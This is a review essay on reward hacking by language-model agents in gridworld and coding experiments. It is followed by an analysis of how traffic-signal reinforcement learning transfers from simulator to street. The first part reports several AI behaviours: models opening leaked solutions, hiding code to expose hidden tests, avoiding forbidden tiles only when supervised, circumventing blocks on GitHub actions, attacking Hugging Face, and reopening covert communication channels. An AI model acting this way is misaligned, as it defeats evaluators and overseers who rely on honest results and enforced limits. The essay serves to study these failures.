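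Çağatan and Zhao tested the objection in the boat race by adding one sentence that told Qwen Instruct to complete laps. Its true reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which is equivalent to about 2.7 laps out of a possible 6.25. This closed 54% of the gap to Qwen Thinking, which earned 48.42 without any instructions. Çağatan and Zhao stress how far Qwen Instruct still fell short and conclude that the prompt was not the main problem. But the remaining gap could easily be a difference in skill, since Qwen Instruct also earned little proxy reward. They also did not repeat the test with GPT-5-mini, the model that showed the loop.

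Coding tasks are a better test because the models know what the task is. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, gave 89 programming tasks an extra folder containing the solution and the hidden tests, and recorded whether each model opened the files. They varied only the instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which the model used the folder.

| Model | No instruction | Vague warning not to hack | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
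|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. Clearer instructions removed most or all of the behaviour for four of the five models, much as stating the goal helped in the boat race.

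The objection does not explain all of the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro still used the folder in 16.3% of runs after an explicit ban. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and then reasoned that the ban covered only reading the files. Roth and colleagues also consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, because designers seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid. Under that warning, every model used the folder in more than 10% of runs.

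Instructions seem to have helped less in 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the original prompt led to reward hacking in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended.

### Training on the proxy reward

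The models in the first experiment had presumably been through reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the results do not show the effect of training on the gridworld rewards. Çağatan and Zhao therefore trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, in four of the environments. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts (four here) from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

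| Environment and model size | Proxy reward, before → after | True reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat race, 14 billion | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |
| Absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three seeds) | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |

The boat race is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than the first experiment. The trained models ended up close to the 25 and 0 points that pure oscillation earns, so they had learned the exploit almost perfectly, and the smaller models learned it too. True reward also rose, because the untrained models could barely play, but it stopped far below the 50 points available for completing laps.

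The two robustness problems had different outcomes. Models of every size learned to cope with the shifted lava. In island navigation, models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early and loses fewer points than wandering for 50 steps. At 14 billion parameters, one seed learned to reach the goal, but the result was not stable across seeds.

### Did the models fail to explore?

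Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. An agent that starts with random moves stumbles on many routes before it settles on one. A language model can already read the map, so it heads for the nearest apparent reward. If all four attempts in a group take the short path, GRPO has no safer attempt to compare them with, and it reinforces the short path. They tried several remedies:

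- **Larger models.** The exploit in the boat race and the gap in the absent supervisor environment persisted at 14 billion parameters.
- **Scoring individual steps.** A variant called GiGPO also compares different actions taken from the same state. The models converged on the same behaviour.
- **Asking for exploration.** A prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas delayed the exploit in the absent supervisor environment but did not prevent it.
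- **A longer memory.** Showing the last 10 steps instead of 2 made no difference.
- **An entropy bonus.** This rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. A small bonus had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

The account fits island navigation well. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, so a model that reached it often enough would likely learn to go there rather than into the water.

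Exploration helps less with the two specification problems, because it helps only if the behaviour the model discovers earns more reward. In the boat race, even if one of the four attempts had been a perfect lap, GRPO would not have reinforced it more than a perfect oscillation, because both earn the same proxy reward. In the absent supervisor environment, a model that knows both routes still gets more reward by crossing when no supervisor is there.

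The scores of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, suggest that it found the safe route. An episode in which the model crosses the tile earns a true reward of at most 17 points, so to average about 25 it must have taken the detour in at least a third of episodes. Its proxy and true rewards are both consistent with taking the detour in about two thirds of supervised episodes and crossing the tile whenever the supervisor was absent. If so, the model had gone from ignoring the forbidden tile to avoiding it mainly when supervised. Çağatan and Zhao stopped this run before it converged, and more training might have made the pattern clearer.

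This also explains why the remedies failed. All five can help a model find more proxy reward, but none changes which behaviour earns the most. GRPO training also included a mild penalty for drifting from the original model, but the penalty could not help much because that model was too weak to serve as a trusted policy.

### Realistic versions of the grids

Gallego tried a remedy that does add information about the true reward. The agent is a language model whose weights stay fixed. It plans a few episodes and receives a one-bit warning, with no explanation, after each dangerous step. It then reviews the episodes and writes rules for itself to use in the next round. In the side effects environment, for instance, it wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe.

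The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer than the models Çağatan and Zhao tested. The prompts described how each environment worked, including the proxy reward, but did not mention safety. Gallego paired five gridworlds with five office or software tasks. The table gives the typical proxy and true rewards for the safe and unsafe choices in those tasks.

| Gridworld | Text scenario | Unsafe choice | Safe: proxy / true | Unsafe: proxy / true |
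|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Database migration | Overwrite the schema in one irreversible step | 46 / 46 | 48 / 37 |
| Off-switch | Software deployment | Bypass a review that might halt the release | 47 / 47 | 47 / 47 |
| Absent supervisor | Compliance review | Skim three documents at once | 39 / 39 | 27 / 15 |
| Boat race | Support tickets | Close tickets without resolving them | 10 / 10 | 30 / −10 |
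| Whisky and gold | Coding | Use a plugin that corrupts later actions | 43 / 43 | −3 / −8 |

The method worked in both kinds of environment. By the third round, neither model triggered any warnings in any text scenario, over three seeds. The gridworld results were slightly less consistent. One Gemini seed still triggered 26 warnings in the boat race. In the absent supervisor environment, Claude's median number of warnings was zero, but its median true reward was only 25 out of 41. A warning appears in that environment only when the true reward is lower than the proxy reward, so an agent that crosses the tile under supervision loses points on both and receives no warning.

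Without the warnings, the paired environments did not always lead to the same behaviour. Both models sailed proper laps in the boat race but closed every ticket without resolving it in the ticket scenario, a problem that testing only the grid would have missed. The difference probably comes from the rewards rather than the more realistic setting, since misbehaving in the boat race gains nothing, whereas closing a ticket without resolving it earns three times as much as resolving it.

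The other scenarios also differ from their gridworlds in important ways. Skimming documents lowers proxy reward as well as true reward, so agents that reviewed only their rewards learned to avoid it. Only the database and ticket scenarios still test whether an agent will misbehave when misbehaviour increases its proxy reward.

Gallego also reports that reviewing rewards without warnings made safety worse. In the boat race, this led Claude to sail the wrong way, but its proxy reward fell from 10 to −5, so it was not hacking the reward successfully. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because these agents were told in their prompt after every episode that there had been no safety warnings, even when they had done something dangerous.

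In the experiments, a program generated warnings instantly from the true reward, but in real use someone would have to supply them. When half of all harmless steps also triggered false warnings, true reward fell by 15% on average and by 59% in the absent supervisor environment. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are probably more harmful, since an agent cannot learn to avoid a danger that nobody flags. The scenarios are also realistic mainly in their wording. Each offers a short list of actions with fixed scores, whereas a real database migration can go wrong in many more ways.

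### Reward hacking in frontier models

By 2025, evaluators were finding reward hacking in the most capable models on tasks not designed to elicit it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task setup to get impossibly high scores. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

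Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was so common that METR did not consider its estimates of the model's *time horizon* reliable. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. This difference is the same gap between proxy and true reward as in the grid games, but the evaluators had to find the exploits before they could calculate it.

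AI laboratories have reported similar behavior in their own models. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers online. It found them in two documented runs and failed in sixteen. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked its coding agents from certain actions on GitHub, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

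Reinforcement is the part of the mechanism that matches best. If cheating succeeds in training, it earns reward and becomes more likely, just as oscillation did in the boat race. The Qwen team's published training curves with and without its block on cheating support this. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that, as training progressed, the model o3 increasingly favoured what it predicted the grader would reward over what people had asked for. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that coding models learn to look for leaked answers when their training environments contain them. Nearly every model in that study tried to find the answer even in a test environment with the answer removed, so the habit seems to persist after the loophole that created it is gone.

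Researchers can reproduce reward hacking on a small scale outside grids. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, the algorithm that Çağatan and Zhao used. A leaky checker supplies the reward, and a strict one measures real success. But these models first learn about the checker from the prompt or from earlier training documents, while the models in the gridworlds needed no such help.

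That difference matters for the claim that models settle on the first rewarding strategy. The exploit in the boat race is easier than the task, but a coding model may have to search for one. Gui found that models usually made an honest attempt first and looked for the answer after getting stuck, mostly on the hardest problems. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks, but half of the first hacks in their tests came in the first quarter of the run, probably because the folder with the solution was easy to find. A model may therefore take an easy exploit immediately and a difficult one only as a last resort. In earlier text games by Roth and colleagues, models also generally hacked more when the game was harder and less when the exploit was harder.

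### What has no counterpart in a grid

A gridworld agent cannot knowingly defy anyone, since there is no user and no instruction to disobey. The frontier models METR studied in 2025 showed that they knew their behaviour was not what users wanted, and they disavowed cheating when asked. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating only if the model leaves the task's stated scope or breaks an explicit rule, which largely avoids the guessing objection. CyberScoop reported that every model the institute tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Reading a model's reasoning was enough to expose the off-switch mistake in the grid, but it would miss many of these cases.

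An agent with four moves cannot leave its environment, but some language-model agents can. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Rogero describes how models in training had already exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system to communicate. A designer can list every possible exploit in the boat race and correct the reward, but no one can do that for a model with access to a computer network.

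Rogero reports that when Anthropic's models learned to hack rewards, they also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Models in a gridworld have no opportunity to do either, so researchers would have to test them elsewhere to find out whether training on the boat race has a similar effect.

Hacking rates are unlikely to carry over from grid games to frontier models, because they differ widely even between coding tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in Roth and colleagues' own test and least often in ImpossibleBench. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends that researchers report what opportunities the model had to cheat and whether the behaviour continued once they closed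 the loophole.

Newer models have also replaced the ones that Çağatan and Zhao tested. Gallego's are more recent, but no one appears to have published gridworld results for models as recent as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such models would probably misread the map less often, which would remove some of the failures. They would still have to guess which tiles the designers had forbidden, so the most useful new experiment would state the rules and then reward the model for breaking them.

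A remedy that works on small models may not help larger ones. The Decoder reported that, in one experiment, nine copies of Claude outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem within five days. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The copies had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

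## How far do traffic-signal results carry from simulator to street?

Learned signal controllers can beat well-tuned conventional ones in fairly realistic simulations, but their advantage can disappear when traffic differs from what they trained on. There is much less evidence from real streets. A well-publicised pilot in San Anselmo, California, does not appear to have used reinforcement learning. In the clearest field test of a reinforcement-learning controller, traffic engineers approved the routine signal plans in advance.

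### What a one-junction simulation leaves out

A signal controller on a real street would have to handle other junctions, sensor errors and pedestrians, none of which Traffic Control simulates.

| Left out | What could go wrong on a street |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians | The agent changes the lights before people have finished crossing |
| Faulty detectors | A lane with a dead detector looks empty, so its queue stays at red |
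| All-red intervals and longer minimum greens | Changing the lights takes longer than the agent learned to expect, so frequent changes waste more time |
| Unusual demand | After a crash or a concert, the agent keeps to habits that suited ordinary traffic |
| Neighbouring junctions | The agent gives green to cars that cannot move because the road ahead is full |
| Drivers who adapt | Shorter waits attract more cars, so traffic no longer matches the training data |
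| Buses and lorries | Queues clear more slowly than the agent expects |

Even simulations of real places leave some of this out. Alsaqabi, who modelled a junction in Kuwait, treated all vehicles as identical passenger cars.

A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second covers about 17 metres during Vidali's 10-second green and 4-second yellow, so on a road 25 metres wide they would still be crossing when the other traffic got a green light. A real controller would have to hold the lights for longer, which would rule out some of the quick changes the agent had learned to rely on.

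A faulty detector could cause the behaviour that Carmel and Katz tried to remove. If a dead detector makes a lane look empty, the agent has no reason to give it a green, however long the queue. The decision tree would not reveal the mistake, because it uses the same inputs. If a detector always reports a car, the agent would keep giving green to an empty lane. Engineers can set a conventional controller to serve a lane in every cycle when its detector fails, but a learned controller needs a similar rule or training with broken detectors.

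Vidali's reward ignores cars that have passed through the junction, so an agent could earn reward by sending them into a road that is already jammed. Pan and colleagues would call this a reward with the wrong scope. The problem cannot show up in a simulation of a single junction with no neighbours.

Drivers' reactions are harder to include. The simulations described below use fixed demand patterns, so a better controller never attracts extra cars. On a street, some drivers would probably switch to the faster route, which would reduce the improvement and might move queues elsewhere.

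### Changing the demand at a realistic junction

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) examined several of these issues at once in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated a junction in SUMO with the signal structure that controllers on American streets use.

This structure has eight phases, one for each left turn and each straight-ahead movement. The phases form two groups called rings, and one phase from each ring can be green at a time. A barrier separates the main-street phases from the cross-street phases, so both rings must finish with one street before either can start on the other. That leaves eight permitted pairs, compared with four configurations in Traffic Control. The extra pairs let traffic from one approach turn left and go straight at the same time, which helps when traffic is much heavier in one direction.

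Before each decision, the program makes it practically impossible to choose any pair that the minimum green and clearance times don't allow. The agent therefore learns under these rules instead of first encountering them on a street.

Kwesiga and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline than the fixed cycle that many studies use. They compared the learned controller with *actuated* control, in which detectors extend or end each green as cars arrive, and optimised the actuated timings separately for every demand pattern in the test.

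One agent trained on demand pattern A, and another on patterns A, B and C. The table compares their performance with the baseline's. The dissimilarity score is 0 for identical patterns and rises as they diverge.

| Test pattern | Dissimilarity from A | Dissimilarity from the closest of A, B and C | Agent trained on A | Agent trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 11.1–30.0% less delay | 11.1–31.7% less delay |
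| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay on most movements, but not westbound straight on | Much the same |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay for eastbound traffic | Less delay on most movements, slightly more on two quiet left turns |

The ranges in the first row cover the eight movements. Both agents improved all eight on familiar traffic, so training on three patterns did little harm to performance there. On pattern D, the agent trained only on A did worse than conventional control on eastbound movements, where demand had changed most.

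The other agent did better than actuated control on most movements but worse on a few, so the abstract slightly overstates the result by calling it consistently better. Its test was also easier than the first agent's, because pattern D was fairly close to pattern B, which it had trained on. The experiment therefore does not show how it would handle traffic as unfamiliar as D was to the first agent.

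The two quiet left turns are a mild case of starving a minor road. Each had 60 cars an hour, and Kwesiga and colleagues explain that an agent trained to minimise overall delay may give such movements less priority. Suppose that serving one waiting car means holding 20 others for 10 seconds. This adds 200 seconds of delay, so it reduces overall delay only if it saves the single driver more than 200 seconds. Otherwise, the agent would be following its reward by making that driver wait, and more training would not change that. A city that objects to such waits would have to give long delays extra weight or set a maximum time at red.

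The 11 to 32% savings also come only from simulations with demand between about half and just over the full capacity of the junction. When traffic is lighter, minimum green times largely determine what the signals do, and when it is much heavier, both controllers behave almost like a fixed cycle. Savings over a whole day would therefore probably be smaller. The junction was hypothetical, with default driver behaviour and no right turns, and the team left faulty sensors to future work.

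Training directly on a street to avoid these gaps would be impractical. The agent trained on three patterns needed about 1,250 simulated hours, or 52 days of continuous traffic, for its performance to level off, and its early decisions would have been close to random.

### Training on varied and difficult traffic

The usual alternative is to vary the simulation so that the agent cannot depend on details that will differ on a street. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, varied the share of cars turning at each junction. They argue that an agent trained on constant shares can memorise a timetable, such as changing the lights every 15 seconds, and ignore the traffic.

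At the start of each training run, the program multiplies the shares of cars going straight on, turning left and turning right by separate random factors, then rescales them to add up to 1. If 70% of cars go straight on, 20% turn left and 10% turn right, factors of 0.8, 1.5 and 1 give 56, 30 and 10. After rescaling, the shares are about 58%, 31% and 10%. The team kept the total number of cars constant, because heavier traffic lowers the reward however well the agent performs, which makes learning less stable.

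The test used a model of five junctions along a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. All the agents trained on the busy morning hour, with about 4,800 cars, and were also tested on a late evening hour with about 1,800. The table gives average travel times in seconds for agents that could observe neighbouring junctions. MaxPressure is a simple rule for choosing the green phase with the greatest "pressure" from queues.

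| Controller | Busy hour | Quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 383.9 | 129.2 |
| MaxPressure | 265.8 | 126.6 |
| Learned, constant turning shares | 249.5 | 130.3 |
| Learned, varied turning shares | 230.6 | 124.4 |

Without the variation, the learned controller did better than both conventional methods in the busy hour and worse than both in the quiet hour. With it, the controller beat both in the quiet hour, but its lead over MaxPressure was only 1.7%, which could be chance. In the busy hour, the variation reduced travel time but raised average waiting time from 215.5 to 231.0 seconds, so whether it helped there depends on the measure.

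A more targeted approach is to look for the traffic that a controller handles worst. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, simulated nine junctions with the spacing of streets in central Athens. They did this in three stages:

1. Train the signal controllers on evenly spread traffic.
2. Train a second agent to make things difficult for them. Every ten minutes it chooses a blend of eight demand patterns, and its reward is the total time that cars spend waiting.
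3. Train the controllers further on the traffic that this opponent chooses.

The longest average queue across all the patterns fell by 51%, from 105 cars to 51. Neither version had trained on the pattern based on the city of Sioux Falls, where the queue fell by 42%, from 66 cars to 38. Only one of the eight patterns came from recorded traffic, and the original controllers did worst on it, which suggests that relying on tidy synthetic demand is risky.

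It is less clear that searching for the worst case helped. The improved controllers had over a quarter more training than the originals, and they trained on a range of patterns instead of one. Queues fell by at least 20% on every pattern, including a nearly uniform one much like the original training traffic, which suggests that the original controllers had room for improvement in general. Giving a third set of controllers the same extra training on an equal blend of the eight patterns would have shown whether the search itself helped. Pei and colleagues also did not compare their controllers with actuated control.

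### Calibration and correction

Calibration also narrows the gap between simulator and street, by making the simulator more like a particular place. Huang, Chen and colleagues matched their model's lanes to satellite images and field surveys, and took traffic volumes from a day of detector data. The model still included only four-wheeled vehicles, a serious omission in Taiwan, where scooters are common.

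The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarizes a study of 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue. The researchers calibrated demand to public counts of cars and turning movements. A learned controller that accounted for congestion further upstream reduced the total time vehicles spent in the network by roughly 18%, from about 2,303 hours under the city's signal plan to 1,878. Calibration makes this estimate more relevant to Toronto, but matching the number of cars does not ensure that simulated drivers brake, pull away or change lanes as real ones do.

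Engineers can find such errors by comparing the simulator's predictions with what happens at the junction. If the simulator predicts that ten seconds of green will clear five cars but only four get through, a queue of 20 needs 50 seconds of green instead of 40. Engineers can then adjust the simulator and retrain the agent, or use a controller that plans with a traffic model and update that model.

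Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Under Observation Mismatch for Traffic Signal Control*, took the second route, and also dealt with sensors that differ between cities. Their controller has separate parts:

- An *adapter* converts the local sensor readings into a standard description of where cars are and how fast they are moving.
- A *dynamics model* predicts how that description will change under each sequence of lights.
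- A planner picks the sequence with the least predicted congestion, carries out its first step and then plans again.

At a new site, the team trains a new adapter and fine-tunes the dynamics model already trained on other sites. They tested this on three simulated road networks. All three provided the number of cars near each junction. One also provided average speeds, another the number of cars passing the middle of each road, and the third the number of cars entering the junction. The controller had 60 simulated hours to adapt to each network. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

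| Network | Junctions | MaxPressure | Separate adapter and dynamics model | Single combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | 16 | 303.3 | 278.0 | 372.0 |
| Manhattan, smaller | 48 | 250.1 | 168.4 | 197.0 |
| Manhattan, larger | 196 | 564.4 | 538.9 | 704.3 |

The separate parts made a large difference, and the controller beat MaxPressure by 4.5% to 33%. Many other learned controllers did worse than a fixed cycle when limited to the same 60 hours.

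However, all three networks ran in the same simulator, so the underlying rules of driving never changed. The dynamics model adapted to new roads and traffic flows, but the experiment did not test whether it could correct a simulator's mistakes about real drivers. The adapter also learned from the exact position of every simulated car, which a real city would seldom have. The experiment varied what the sensors measured but did not include sensor failures.

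### The San Anselmo pilot

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a field pilot at the Hub, the busiest junction in Marin County, where a new controller began operating in August 2025. It reports that time spent in traffic fell by about 30%, saving drivers a combined 91 hours.

The department's entry is based on a CBS News report by Ramos (2025), *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection*, not on its own measurements. The figure seems to come from the manufacturer, Roundabout Technologies. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reports that the company's initial analysis found waits fell by over 30% at peak hours. A town official called the data imperfect and said the town was repeating its traffic study to make the comparison fair. In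 KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the public works director gave a lower estimate of about 25% between roughly 4 and 6 p.m.

The figures are also inconsistent if the 30% reduction in delay applies to the whole day. About 65,000 vehicles use the junction each weekday, so saving 91 hours a day is a saving of about five seconds per vehicle. If that were 30% of the delay, the average delay before the pilot would have been only 17 seconds, but the director described typical delays of a few minutes. Most likely, the reduction was large at peak times and small or absent for the rest of the day.

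The pilot is also weak evidence about learned controllers. In Y Combinator's *Roundabout Technologies*, the company describes a system that uses cameras to map everything at the junction, simulates the possible signal states and picks the one with the shortest waits. According to the government entry, it runs these simulations up to ten times a second and chooses only from allowable signal plans. Neither source mentions reinforcement learning. The system may have learned to recognise vehicles from images, but it appears to choose the lights by planning ahead.

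This design avoids part of the transfer problem because the planner starts from the real positions of cars several times a second, which leaves little time for its errors to build up. An agent trained in a simulator carries the simulator's errors into every decision. The baseline was also weak. The earlier signals ran on timers, according to KTVU, and an actuated controller would probably have achieved some of the same improvement.

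### A language model on ten junctions

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Traffic-R1, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning to control traffic signals. Training first rewarded it for matching expert-approved decisions in 3,000 traffic situations, and then for keeping queues and waits short in a simulated grid of 16 junctions.

The team put it to work on ten junctions in a large Chinese city. For six weeks, Traffic-R1 and manual control by human operators took turns, a week at a time, and the team compared the weekday evening peaks. The average queue was 9.3% shorter with Traffic-R1, the longest queue was 4.4% shorter, and operators spent about 75% less time on the work. (The abstract gives the average reduction more cautiously, as over 5%.)

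Alternating weeks is a better design than a single before-and-after comparison, because a gradual change in traffic affects both methods. But each method had only about 15 evenings, and the results don't include a measure of how much queues varied from day to day. One unusual week could account for much of the 9.3%.

In the trial, Traffic-R1 drafted signal plans rather than controlling the lights directly. For routine traffic, another program forecast the next day's flows from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drew up a plan, and human experts reviewed it before use. The model made immediate adjustments only for incidents, and then under supervision. Zou and colleagues explain that safety rules and regulations make fully automatic control infeasible. The trial shows that the model can draft good plans for experts to check, which is a different task from choosing the next green every few seconds.

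Training had also left out the pedestrian phase that the city requires during the morning and evening peaks, so the team had to add it.

Simulations in the same paper seem to show that older learned controllers do badly on roads they were not trained on, but the numbers need checking. For one of these controllers, CoLight, the average travel times with and without training on the test roads differ by exactly 200.00, 200.00, 250.00, 200.00 and 100.00 seconds across five sets of traffic. Separate simulation runs would almost never differ by such round amounts.

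### Whether anyone measured the undesirable behaviour

Average delay can fall while some road users are treated much worse, so trials need a separate check for this. A pilot on State Route 68 in Monterey County, California, included one. TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), a presentation to the county's transport agency, gives early results for an adaptive system that the company Miovision switched on in May 2026. The presentation does not describe the system as trained by reinforcement learning.

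On the main road, the westbound morning peak journey fell from 43 minutes 48 seconds to 38 minutes 8 seconds, or 13%. An afternoon peak journey rose from 28 minutes 56 seconds to 33 minutes 9 seconds, or over 14%. Each comparison uses one day in March and one in May, so both changes could partly reflect ordinary variation. The evaluation also found more delay on the side streets. A report of main-road journey times alone would have omitted this drawback, which is the same kind that Kwesiga and colleagues found on their quiet left turns.

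The other trials reported less. The San Anselmo trial published figures for waiting time and hours saved. Zou and colleagues recorded the length of the longest queue, which might show that a busy road was severely neglected but not that one driver was stuck on an otherwise empty side street. None of the three trials reported how often the lights gave an empty lane a green light while others waited, or how often road users nearly collided.

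Some of this would be fairly easy to measure. The San Anselmo system already tracks the positions of cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians. With a record of the lights, the town could count greens given to empty lanes, much as Carmel and Katz did, and look for moments when two road users came dangerously close.

Measuring delay alone can also misrepresent what a city wants. Google's Green Light project suggests changes to signal timings, which engineers can accept or reject. The City of Boston reports an average 13.5% reduction in delay where it used the suggestions. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored them because the city had set some lights to favour buses or keep traffic out of residential areas. An agent trained to minimise stops would remove those settings.

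### Safeguards against conflicting greens

Engineers do not rely on learned software to separate crossing traffic. As in Traffic Control, the agents described above can choose only compatible movements, and Pei and colleagues add a fixed five-second clearance whenever the lights change.

In North America, the roadside cabinet usually contains a safeguard that works independently of the controller, called a *conflict monitor* or malfunction management unit. It measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and compares the lit signals with a list of permitted combinations set in hardware by a technician. If two conflicting greens stay on for more than about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights. Because it checks the lamp circuits instead of the software's requests, it also catches wiring faults.

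A learned controller cannot hold two conflicting greens on unless the hardware monitor also fails. But triggering the monitor sets the signals to flashing, which would cause long delays at a busy junction. Engineers would want to rule out requests for conflicting greens in software first.

The monitor cannot detect decisions that are legal but bad. It has no information about queues, so it accepts a green for an empty lane, a ten-minute wait on a side street, or a green that sends cars into a full road. Rear-end collisions were already a problem on State Route 68 in peak hours, and a controller that changes the lights at awkward moments could make them more common without ever showing a conflicting green, so the monitor would not stop it.

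Fixed rules can handle some of these problems without learning. A maximum red time would protect the side street, and if a detector covers the exit, a rule could stop the controller from sending cars into a full road. Penalties and shields are more useful where the right decision depends on the state of the whole junction, as with Pranger and colleagues' shields for balancing queues. Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy could also suit signals well, because most cities already have one in their actuated control. However, the agent might then keep any poor timings for pedestrians.
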